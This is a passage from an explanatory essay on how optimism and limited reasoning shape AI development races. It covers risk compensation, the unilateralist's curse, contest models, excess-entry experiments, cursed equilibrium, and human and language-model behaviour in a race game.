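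This depends on the states having already been careful. At high enmity, they may already be deploying their most powerful versions. A real improvement then reduces the danger, as Stafford and colleagues point out. If the states only imagine an improvement, they can't become much less careful than they already are.

Risk compensation can also occur without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory that decides how capable a system to deploy after other people have done safety work. If the laboratory considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe, it uses every safety improvement to deploy a more capable system, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work there is. If it values life without AI more highly, which the author thinks is more typical, additional safety work can lower the chance of survival. In the first case, if the laboratory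 believes others have done twice as much safety work as they have, the chance of survival falls from 37% to 14%.

These extreme results require that the laboratory could always gain a lot from more capability. Once it is building nearly everything it would build if there were no danger, it has little room to respond to safety work by building more capable systems, so safety work has its intended effect. One commenter on the essay argued that AI development is already in this position because nobody is holding back much. The author agreed that there is currently little restraint but expects this to change if AI systems come to offer enormous benefits at a large risk. False reassurance would then do more harm, because developers would have more caution to give up. If the big laboratories keep to the slower pace they endorsed in September, false reassurance will matter more than it did when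 they were moving at full speed.

One possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. The essay's author suggests that it may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The author also recommends favouring safety work that developers underrate. Another commenter concluded that when developers overrate safety work, somebody should tell them how little it has achieved.

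### One optimist among cautious rivals

Disaster becomes more likely even if only one developer is optimistic. In the first example, there are two teams, μ = 1, the enmity is 1, and nobody knows any capability. If one team has correct beliefs and the other has a k of 0.8, and they agree to disagree, the optimist chooses a safety level of 0.38. Its rival lowers its own safety from 0.5 to 0.46 to stay competitive. The risk of disaster is 59%, compared with 50% if neither were optimistic and 75% if both were. The optimist wins more often than its rival but is worse off than it would be with correct beliefs, because so many of its wins end in disaster.

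*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which a single optimist does as much damage as a whole group of optimists. Every developer ends up with a product, and looser restrictions make a product stronger. A catastrophe occurs if the least restricted product passes an unknown threshold. Otherwise, the developers compete for a prize, and those with stronger products are more likely to win.

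Polborn proves that all developers choose the same level of restrictions in any equilibrium in pure strategies (where nobody randomises), even if they value the prize differently. A developer with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival can improve its chance of winning by loosening them to match. This adds no risk, because the rival's product already determines the danger, so every developer matches the most reckless one.

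In Polborn's model, developers differ in how much they want to win but agree about the risk. A small extension lets them hold mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose there are two developers, winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad, and making a product 1% stronger improves its odds in the competition by about 3%. In one of Polborn's numerical examples, where the danger grows in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions, the formula then gives a risk of 6.7% in the safest equilibrium. If one developer believes the risk is half its true value, it loosens its restrictions until it estimates the risk at 6.7%, so the true risk is 13.3%. The other developer knows the true risk but loosens its restrictions too.

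Polborn also found that a race between two developers is the most dangerous. With more competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so developers gain less from recklessness. A third developer lowers the risk in the example from 6.7% to 6.1%. But if the newcomer underestimates the risk by more than about 9%, the race becomes more dangerous than it was with two.

Whether one optimist could do this much harm in reality depends on whether a cautious developer can make the world safer by itself. It can in the Armstrong model, where only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and the cautious developer might win. Polborn's model instead assumes that one developer's caution doesn't protect anyone from the others, which seems more realistic when several companies release powerful systems at about the same time.

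### The unilateralist's curse

Even when developers are not competing for a prize, the most optimistic one may decide what happens to everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which each member wants only what is best for everybody, but any member can act alone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

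Suppose that several developers could each deploy an AI system whose true value to the world is −1. Each developer's estimate of that value equals the true value plus a random error, and each deploys if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is zero, so no developer is biased.

Each developer deploys if its error is above 1, which has a 16% chance of happening. The chance that nobody in a group of N developers deploys is therefore 0.84^N. With five developers this is 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one deploys. Although the average estimate is more accurate in a larger group, whether anyone deploys depends on the highest estimate, which is further from the truth.

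Bostrom and colleagues stress that the curse can occur even when nobody's judgement is biased. A shared optimistic bias that adds 0.5 to every estimate raises the chance of deployment from 16% to 31% with one developer and from 58% to 84% with five.

Assuming that errors are independent may overstate the curse. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five developers would be no more likely to deploy than one. But their shared bias would remain, so the chance of deployment would be 31% rather than 16%.

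Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to avoid the curse. The developers could share their evidence and reasoning, take a majority vote, or leave the decision to an existing institution or to one arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest. The table shows how likely five developers are to deploy the harmful system under some of these rules.

| How the five decide | No bias | Shared optimistic bias of 0.5 |
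|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 58% | 84% |
| One decides for all | 16% | 31% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 17% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 13% |

All the rules help a great deal even when every developer is optimistic. But voting and averaging only cancel errors that differ between developers, so much of the remaining danger comes from the bias they share. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argued that much of today's technical safety work is valuable because it gives developers a shared understanding of the risk, which keeps an outlier from pressing ahead. That is true as long as the shared understanding is not too optimistic.

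A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the ability to undertake a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and so never developed that ability. If voting is limited to those who are able to act, the result leans towards the optimists. This would be a problem in AI, where people who consider the technology too dangerous to build are unlikely to run a leading laboratory.

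Developers that can't communicate can still protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think the item is worth, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated its value most. If most projects have a value near zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each developer should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two developers, and above 1 if there are four. With four developers, the higher threshold lowers the chance that at least one deploys the harmful system from 50% to 9%, or from 77% to 24% with the shared bias of 0.5. Developers that don't know about their bias can't allow for it, so their threshold is still too low.

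*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, emphasises that the unilateralist's curse only affects naive decision-makers. A rational developer would notice that its choice matters only if all the others have decided against deploying, and would take their restraint as evidence that it is too optimistic. In a race this evidence is harder to interpret, since the others may have held back only because they weren't ready. Developers also have to think to learn from their rivals' choices, which people often fail to do.

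Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues that unilateral action has benefited society overall, because many advances came from individuals who defied established norms. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They caution that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They add that unilateral action may have been useful in the past because societies were too deferential to authority, but that modern science rewards originality and may no longer need this correction.

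The historical record is also a poor guide to actions that could cause irreversible disaster. A society can benefit from trying many bold ideas only if it survives the ones that fail. The case for letting individual developers follow their own judgement is therefore much stronger for an ordinary product than for a system that some competitors believe could be catastrophic.

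## How optimism changes effort and entry

In the Armstrong model, a team's capability is fixed before the race begins, and the team can improve its chances only by cutting safety. Real developers also decide how much to spend on chips and researchers, and whether to join the race. Economists model such decisions as contests, games in which players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. Several have analyzed how overconfidence affects contests, with examples such as patent races, elections and wars.

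### A race as a raffle

In a Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as in a raffle with no refunds where buying 30 of the 100 tickets gives a 30% chance. If the prize is worth 1, two well-informed players each spend 0.25 in equilibrium, while five each spend 0.16, or 0.80 in total. In general, each of n players spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value, so total spending is (n − 1)/n of that value, which is always less than the prize is worth.

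*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies players who each believe that their own effort counts λ times as much as it really does. If the contest were a raffle, a player with a λ of 2 would think each of her tickets was as good as two of anyone else's. She would know the price of a ticket and the value of the prize. She would also know that the other players believe the same about their own tickets, and would think they are mistaken.

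If she spends a and the others spend A between them, she puts her chance of winning at λa/(λa + A). She keeps buying until one more unit of spending would add only one unit to her expected winnings, which happens when λA/(λa + A)² = 1. If all n players have the same λ, then A = (n − 1)a, and each spends

λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)².

The table shows what this formula gives for different numbers of players.

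| Players | Spending of each with correct beliefs (λ = 1) | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.222 | 0.25 |

Overconfidence makes players spend less when there are two of them and, at these levels, more when there are five. Each player thinks its chance of winning is p = λ/(λ + n − 1), and its spending is p(1 − p). Spending is highest when p is one half, because extra effort seems most worthwhile when the outcome seems evenly balanced.

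Greater confidence increases effort until λ = n − 1, where each player thinks it is as likely to win as all its rivals combined, and reduces effort beyond that. Two well-informed players are already at this point because their chances are even, so any overconfidence makes both think they are ahead, and they try less hard. Five well-informed players each have a 20% chance. If λ is 2, each thinks its chance is 33%, and they try harder because winning seems more attainable.

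With five players and a λ of 2, total spending is 1.11, more than the prize is worth. Each player expects an average gain of 0.11 but actually loses 0.02 on average. Even a λ of about 1.53, which makes a 20% chance look like 28%, leads five players to spend the whole value of the prize. Two overconfident players do better than two well-informed ones because each still wins half the time but spends less.

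### Optimism that makes two rivals try harder

Other kinds of overconfidence can increase effort even when there are only two players. *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) considers a player who underestimates its cost of effort. If one of two otherwise equal players thinks this cost is 20% lower than it is, that player exerts effort of 0.31, while its well-informed rival exerts slightly less than 0.25, and the overconfident player wins 56% of the time. Overconfidence can even leave a player better off. For example, a player whose costs are half its rival's benefits from thinking they are 20% lower still, because its extra effort discourages the rival.

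A player who underestimates costs by 20% behaves exactly like one who overestimates the prize by 25%. This will matter for AI, where the size of the prize is very uncertain.

Effort can also rise in a rank-order tournament, such as salespeople competing for a bonus, where each player's output is effort plus some luck and the highest output wins. *Positive Self-Image in Tournaments* (Santos-Pinto, 2010) finds that the effect of overconfidence depends on its size and on how luck is distributed. If luck follows a normal distribution, two mildly overconfident players both work harder. In one simple case, with a prize of 1 and a cost of half the square of effort, raising λ from 1 to 2 raises effort from 0.40 to 0.65. An extremely overconfident player may instead expect to win without any effort.

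*How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) proves that mistaken confidence can raise both players' effort in a tournament but never in a Tullock contest between equals. The outcome of a Tullock contest depends only on the ratio of efforts. A player who works 10% more improves that ratio by 10% whether or not they are overconfident, so overconfidence gives them no additional reason to work and makes them think they are ahead. The outcome of a tournament depends on the difference in output, so a player who thinks each hour of their work produces twice as much also thinks an extra hour would widen the gap twice as much.

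The same distinction affects who wins. Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?*, finds that in a tournament against a well-informed rival, a little overconfidence can improve a worker's chance of promotion, but too much reduces it. In a two-player Tullock contest between equals, even slight overconfidence lowers a player's chance of winning. A player with a λ of 2 spends 0.23 against its rival's 0.25 and wins 48% of the time.

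### Two countries or many companies

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris defend their version by arguing that leaders and entrepreneurs usually understand the stakes and the effort required, but judge their own prospects too favourably. This fits a developer that pays the market price for its chips and thinks its researchers are better than everyone else's. Their argument is less convincing about the prize, because nobody knows what winning a race to advanced AI would be worth, and developers could easily overestimate it. With two rivals and a λ of 2, overestimating the prize by an eighth is enough to bring spending back up to 0.25.

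It is also unclear whether ratios or differences decide an AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories whose chances depend on the differences between their arrival dates, which resembles a tournament. But computing power has diminishing returns in the model, so a laboratory that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 25% arrives after 22 months instead of 18.

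Suppose one of Gan's laboratories wrongly believed its research was twice as productive as it is. It would expect to finish in about 11 months, and would think another percentage point of computing power saves 0.08 months instead of the actual 0.11. It would therefore see less reason to add computing power, much like an overconfident player in a two-player Tullock contest. This calculation extends Gan's model, which assumes the laboratories have correct beliefs.

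The Tullock version therefore seems a better fit for a developer that overrates its own research, and the version with underrated costs seems a better fit for one that overrates the prize. In a race between two countries, the first mistake lowers effort and the second raises it. The reduction is also small, since even a λ of 2 lowers effort by only 11%. It would be unwise to count on overconfidence to slow a race between the United States and China.

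In a race between several companies, moderate optimism of either kind increases spending. When companies overrate their own research, a race with three companies leads to more spending than it would if they were well informed, at any λ between 1 and 4. With five companies, this holds at any λ between 1 and 16. Races between countries and between companies also happen at the same time. A government that thinks its country is comfortably ahead may see less need for subsidies, while its companies spend more because each thinks it has a good chance of beating the others.

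### Who joins the race

Overconfidence also attracts more competitors. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove this for Tullock contests in general, even when overconfidence makes everyone spend more and so makes the contest more expensive to enter.

Suppose a developer could earn 0.04 by doing something else. Five well-informed developers would enter, spend 0.16 each and earn a net 0.04 on average. If all potential entrants have a λ of 2, nine enter. Each still thinks it has a 20% chance of winning and still spends 0.16, but total spending rises from 0.80 to 1.44, and each developer loses about 0.05 on average.

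Well-informed players may stay out altogether. A small amount of spending buys a chance of winning equal to that amount divided by the total, so it is worthwhile only if the total is less than the prize. Five optimists with a λ of 2 already spend 1.11, so a well-informed sixth player would lose money by joining. The competitors in such a race are then more optimistic than the people who considered entering it. (If the five had a λ above about 10.5, they would be so sure of winning that they would spend less than the prize, and the sixth player could profitably join.)

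Researchers disagree about whether more competitors make an AI race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model with unknown capabilities, going from five teams to nine lowers safety from 0.4 to 0.22 when μ is 2 and enmity is 1. In Gan's calculations, each laboratory may slow down as others join, but the overall risk still rises. Polborn found that the overall risk falls with more competitors.

The best-known experiment on overconfident entry is in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999). In each round, participants decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. Those who stayed out kept $10. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Ranks were random in half the rounds and based on performance on puzzles or a trivia quiz in the other half. Participants didn't learn their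 ranks until the end.

The entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 a round when ranks were random and −$1.56 when they depended on skill, a difference equivalent to nearly two extra entrants. The gap was wider among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, whose combined profit averaged $13.96 with random ranks and −$13.13 with skill-based ranks. Participants also forecast how many people would enter. Based on these forecasts, Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the main cause was participants' overconfidence in their own skill rather than a failure to expect competition.

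Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, note that six of the eight original sessions included only men. They repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women. Average profits were $29.27 with random ranks and $26.15 with skill-based ranks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding two sessions that weren't directly comparable, they found weak evidence of the original effect. People who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often, mainly because the women among them did worse than the men on a sports and current events quiz and sensibly stayed out. A second experiment, with an addition task, showed no effect of skill-based ranks on entry.

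Excess entry may have other causes. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, and that overconfidence itself plays no role. *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition* (Schüssler, 2018) treats neglect of the competition as a separate source of mistaken beliefs about success. The experimental evidence that overconfidence causes excess entry is therefore weaker than the 1999 results suggest, and the effect may depend a good deal on the competitors and the task.

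### Why people overspend in contests

People in laboratory contests spend far more than the equilibrium level that theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28. The median overspending across the studies was 72%. In the earliest study, pairs of participants competed for $8, and theory predicted that each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more. Overspending also grows with the number of contestants. In one study, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

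Overconfidence doesn't fit the numbers for this overspending very well. As Santos-Pinto and Sekeris acknowledge, their kind of overconfidence would reduce spending in a contest between two players. With more players it would increase spending, but not by enough to match those numbers. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, overspending could reach at most 33% with four players and 153% with nine.

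One of the explanations that Sheremeta discusses is that people make mistakes. A confused participant who picks a number at random will spend more if the budget is larger. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, the equilibrium was 22.5. Participants with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. (People may also spend more simply because they feel richer.)

Some people also enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, over 40% of participants still spent money to win it, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more on the earlier prize, which had real value.

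These findings make it hard to infer a developer's beliefs from its budget. A well-funded laboratory whose leaders badly want to be first might spend more than the prize justifies even if they judge their chances correctly. In experiments with rank-order tournaments, however, average effort is close to what the theory predicts, so competition doesn't always lead to overspending.

### Effort, speed and danger

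In all these contests, a losing player loses only what it spent. No player can cause a disaster that harms the others, and working harder does not mean taking fewer precautions. A developer could spend more on safety research as well as on capabilities, or use the extra money to build a lead that gave it time to be careful. In the AI race experiment described earlier, by contrast, the faster move was also the unsafe one.

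*Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) models a tournament in which players choose effort and risk separately. It finds that overconfident players may choose less risky strategies than rational ones and may then work harder. These players resemble the leader in the Armstrong model that takes more precautions because it overrates its lead. But players in this tournament risk only their own results, so the finding shows little about how they would treat a danger to everyone.

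In Gan's model, faster research by one laboratory raises the risk of a disaster shared by all, and each laboratory takes into account only part of the risk it creates. In the main scenario, the three laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Removing the competition for the prize closes over 90% of this gap if the laboratories still ignore the harm they do to one another. If Gan removes that harm first, competition accounts for less of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, competition's share is 65% in the main scenario and 44% in a scenario where the risk at full speed is only 25%.

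These numbers, which Gan describes as illustrative, show why effort can matter for safety even when no developer deliberately cuts corners. If speed is itself dangerous, optimism that leads several companies to spend more on capability research puts everyone at greater risk. If two rivals instead relaxed because each thought it was winning, the race would be somewhat safer, as long as they didn't also overrate the prize or underrate the danger.

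## Limited reasoning about rivals

Even a developer that doesn't overrate its own ability can expect to win a race it is likely to lose, because it may not think through what its rivals will do. Beginners at chess make a similar mistake when they plan an attack without considering how the opponent will respond.

Nash equilibrium rules out this kind of mistake because it assumes that players predict one another correctly. According to *Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2010), players might do so because they have learned from many similar games or because they work out the equilibrium by reasoning. Learning tends to succeed when players have had plenty of practice, but the race to advanced AI has few precedents. In experiments, people who face an unfamiliar game often depart from equilibrium in systematic ways. Economists have several models of these departures, and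 in all of them players judge their own strength correctly.

### Level-k thinking

In a level-k model, people reason in a small number of steps, k. (This k is unrelated to the k that measures safety optimism.) A level-0 player acts on instinct. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Crawford and colleagues report that most people in experiments reason at level 1 or 2, and perhaps some at level 3. Few if any people are at level 0, which mainly describes how level-1 players expect others to act.

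Suppose two teams in the Armstrong model have equal capabilities and an enmity of 1, and each chooses a safety level in steps of 0.1. The less careful team wins, and a tie gives each an even chance of winning. Suppose also that a level-0 team takes every precaution.

If a level-1 team matches that full safety, it has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If it cuts its safety to 0.9, it expects to win for certain, which is worth 0.9, so it chooses 0.9. A level-2 team expects its rival to choose 0.9 and therefore chooses 0.8. Each further step of reasoning lowers safety by another 0.1, until undercutting no longer helps. Against a rival at 0.2, a team gets 0.1 whether it matches or undercuts. Equilibrium safety is therefore 0.2 or lower, and a team would need eight steps of reasoning to reach 0.2.

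Shallow reasoning makes this race much safer. The risk of disaster is 10% if both teams are at level 1 and 20% if one of them is at level 2, compared with at least 80% in equilibrium. Shallow reasoning also makes the teams overconfident. Two level-1 teams each feel sure of winning and expect a payoff of 0.9, but get 0.45 on average.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about how level-0 players behave, which Crawford and colleagues consider the main issue in building any level-k model. They describe several options, including that level-0 players pick at random. The table shows how much the result changes with this assumption.

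| What a level-0 team does | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every precaution | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Picks a safety level at random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Takes almost no precautions (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If level-0 teams are reckless, a level-1 team gains nothing by undercutting them, because a win without any precautions is worthless. It can only match them, and further reasoning doesn't change this. The risk is then 90%. Aschenbrenner's fear that China could win by being less cautious is much closer to this assumption than to the assumption that level-0 teams are careful, so if developers share his view, shallow reasoning gives little reason to expect a lower risk.

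In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, players expect a mixture of opponents. A level-3 player, for example, thinks that its rivals are spread across levels 0, 1 and 2. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average level. If the average is 1.5 and level-0 teams are fully careful, teams at levels 1 to 3 choose 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as before, but teams at higher levels also choose 0.7. They know that most of their rivals are careful, so a further cut would win them few extra races. The risk between two randomly chosen teams is about 20%. In this model, a few sophisticated developers would not lead all the others to cut safety to the equilibrium level.

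Outsiders could easily mistake shallow reasoning for lead optimism. Suppose one team is 0.3 ahead, enmity is still 1 and level-0 teams are fully careful. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. A level-1 leader expects a careful rival and takes every precaution, just as it would if it greatly overrated its lead. A level-1 laggard expects the leader to be fully careful and overtakes it with a safety level of 0.6, so the risk is 40% instead of the 70% in equilibrium. The leader already knew exactly how far ahead it was, so it needed a better forecast of its rival rather than better information about its lead.

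Most of the studies of biased firms that Aguirregabiria and colleagues list use level-k or cognitive hierarchy models. These studies are useful evidence that real companies mispredict their competitors, but they can't show that a company has unbiased beliefs, because the models don't include rational expectations as a special case. Level-k models that cover several periods also usually keep each firm at the same level throughout. As of 2021, Aguirregabiria and colleagues knew of no study that had applied such models to real firms competing over time, as AI developers do.

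### Noisy choices

In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. They predict one another correctly on average, and they expect their rivals to make mistakes too. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an action with expected payoff u is proportional to exp(ρu), where ρ measures precision. At ρ = 0 players choose at random, and as ρ grows they approach a Nash equilibrium.

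In the race between equal teams, the risk of disaster is 68% when teams choose at random. It is about 70% at ρ = 10, where an extra 0.1 of expected payoff makes a choice 2.7 times as likely, and at least 80% when choices are very precise. Noisier choices therefore make this race a little safer, but they lower the risk much less than a belief that the rival will be careful.

Quantal response models often fit experiments better than equilibrium does, but their predictions depend on the kind of noise the researcher assumes. Crawford and colleagues cite a proof that, without restrictions on the noise, the model can fit any set of data with one observation for each player in each game. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the researcher fixed the form of the noise beforehand.

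### Ignoring why a rival holds back

A rival's choices can also reveal what it knows. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who correctly predict how often others will take each action but neglect how those actions depend on private information. The name comes from the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner overpays by ignoring what the lower bids imply about the item's value.

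In one of their examples, a buyer can offer $1,000 for a used car. Half of all cars are worthless, and the others are worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which kind this car is, and will accept $1,000 only if it is worthless. A rational buyer therefore makes no offer. A cursed buyer knows that half of all sellers would accept but doesn't fully connect a seller's acceptance with the quality of the car.

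A parameter χ (the Greek letter chi), between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the neglect. A player's belief after seeing or imagining an action is

(1 − χ) × the correct updated belief + χ × the original belief.

At χ = 0 the player is fully rational, and at χ = 1 it learns nothing from others' actions. The original chance that the car is good was one half, but the correct chance once it is offered for sale is zero. The buyer gives the original chance a weight of χ, and so estimates the chance at χ/2. The car then seems worth $1,500χ, and the buyer accepts the $1,000 price if χ is above 2/3. Eyster and Rabin found that any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted nearly all the experiments they analysed better than full rationality did.

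The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to deploy a new kind of AI system. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such systems are catastrophically dangerous, and a rival has run tests that show whether they are. If they are dangerous, the rival holds back. If they are safe, it deploys 80% of the time and holds back the other 20% because it isn't ready. The rival therefore holds back 44% of the time, 30% because the systems are dangerous and 14% because it isn't ready. A rational developer that sees the rival hold back raises its estimate of the risk from 30% to 30/44, or about 68%.

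A fully cursed developer keeps its risk estimate at 30%, and a developer with a χ of 0.5 estimates 49%. If deploying seems worthwhile at any risk below 50%, both deploy and the rational developer doesn't. The fully cursed developer acts as if its safety optimism were k = 0.44, although its initial estimate was unbiased.

Cursedness differs from optimism, however, because it also leads developers to ignore good news. If the rival deploys, the system must be safe, but a fully cursed developer still sees a 30% risk. Its risk estimates are right on average across the two cases but too low when an informed rival has found a reason for caution.

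A developer may be less likely to make this mistake when it can see its rival's restraint. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) adapts the theory to players who learn from what they observe but neglect the implications of hypothetical events. If such a developer saw a rival postpone a finished model, it would wonder why. It might not ask what it would mean if every rival with an unannounced model had decided against releasing it, though asking this would protect it from the unilateralist's curse. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) also extends cursedness to games with several stages.

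Cursed players needn't believe that their rivals ignore their own information when they act. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people bid against computer players that copied the participants' own past behaviour. The results were evidence against the idea that people hold false beliefs about how others bid. If cursedness instead comes from failing to think through what an action implies, a developer that is told its rival has better information may also need to be told what the rival's caution means.

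### A race game for experiments

Two experiments from 2026 tested how players behave in an AI race. Both use versions of a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers need a certain number of steps to reach a large prize. In every round, each developer chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs money, and unsafe development is v times as fast. Developers also share some income each round in proportion to their speed. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of losing everything to a setback, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

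In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If two developers are both safe, each expects half the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish v times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Measured per round, mutual safety is better for both if

p > 1 − 1/v.

An individual developer also has to consider what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By being safe, it shares the prize with a safe rival and loses to an unsafe one, so it expects a quarter of the prize. By being unsafe, it beats a safe rival and shares with an unsafe one, so it expects three quarters of the prize, multiplied by v(1 − p). Safety is the better choice only if

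p > 1 − 1/(3v).

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Both developers benefit from speed below 33%, and each chooses safety out of self-interest above 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where both developers would be better off if they were safe but neither has enough reason to be. In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much and safe strategies usually prevail.

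The developers in this model copy strategies that have earned more and occasionally try something else, without forming beliefs. This leads to the same 78% threshold as for a level-1 player, who thinks its rival chooses at random. If developers instead based their decisions on their own estimates of the risk, optimism could change the outcome. For example, if they believed that a true risk of 90% was 60%, they would move from a race in which safe development earns more into the dilemma zone.

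### How people raced

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and told them they each ran a company in a technological race. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2. Unsafe moves were faster and also earned more points immediately. Two safe players got 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

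Only the winner could suffer a setback and lose the points from the race. For a player who was always unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had planned to compare only the two higher risks and added the 10% group later. People seem to respond to risk, but weakly. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict their moves.

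The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. Among players who had just been safe themselves, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 80%. Being behind had a less consistent effect. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when players' first moves were excluded (p = 0.11). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

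These analyses were also exploratory, chosen after the planned tests had found nothing, so the evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title implies. The evidence that people respond to others' recklessness by being reckless themselves is considerably stronger, although it too shows an association and doesn't prove a cause.

The experiment left players no room for lead optimism or safety optimism, because the screen showed them both players' positions and their own accumulated risk. They had to guess only what the rival would do next and how long the race would last. A survey afterwards asked whether they had expected their competitor to be safe or unsafe more often, but the paper reports no analysis of the answers. A player who answered an unsafe move with another might have expected the rival to keep making unsafe moves, wanted revenge or copied what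 seemed to work. Camerer and Lovallo could separate overconfidence from neglect of the competition because they asked participants for forecasts. An AI race experiment could also ask for forecasts, hide the players' positions and pay players for accurate estimates of the gap between them.

The game also differs from a race with catastrophic risk because losing is safe, whereas a global disaster would harm the losers too. In the game, at a maximum risk of 90%, a player may do better by deliberately staying half a step behind an unsafe rival, who then bears all the danger of a setback.

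### How language models raced

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the moves of AI language models in the same two-player game with those of the human players. The table shows how often some of them chose the unsafe move, along with the predictions of an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread, as in the original game by Han and colleagues.

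| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |

People were far more careful than the evolutionary model predicts at the two lower risks and far less careful at the highest. Randomness in people's choices could produce this pattern, since it pushes everyone towards choosing each move half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han found that their evolutionary model fitted people's choices best when they assumed a lot of randomness. But a mixture of consistently careful and consistently reckless people could produce the same averages.

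The language models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, with 54% against 56%, but its sequences of moves were often different. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while over half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them.

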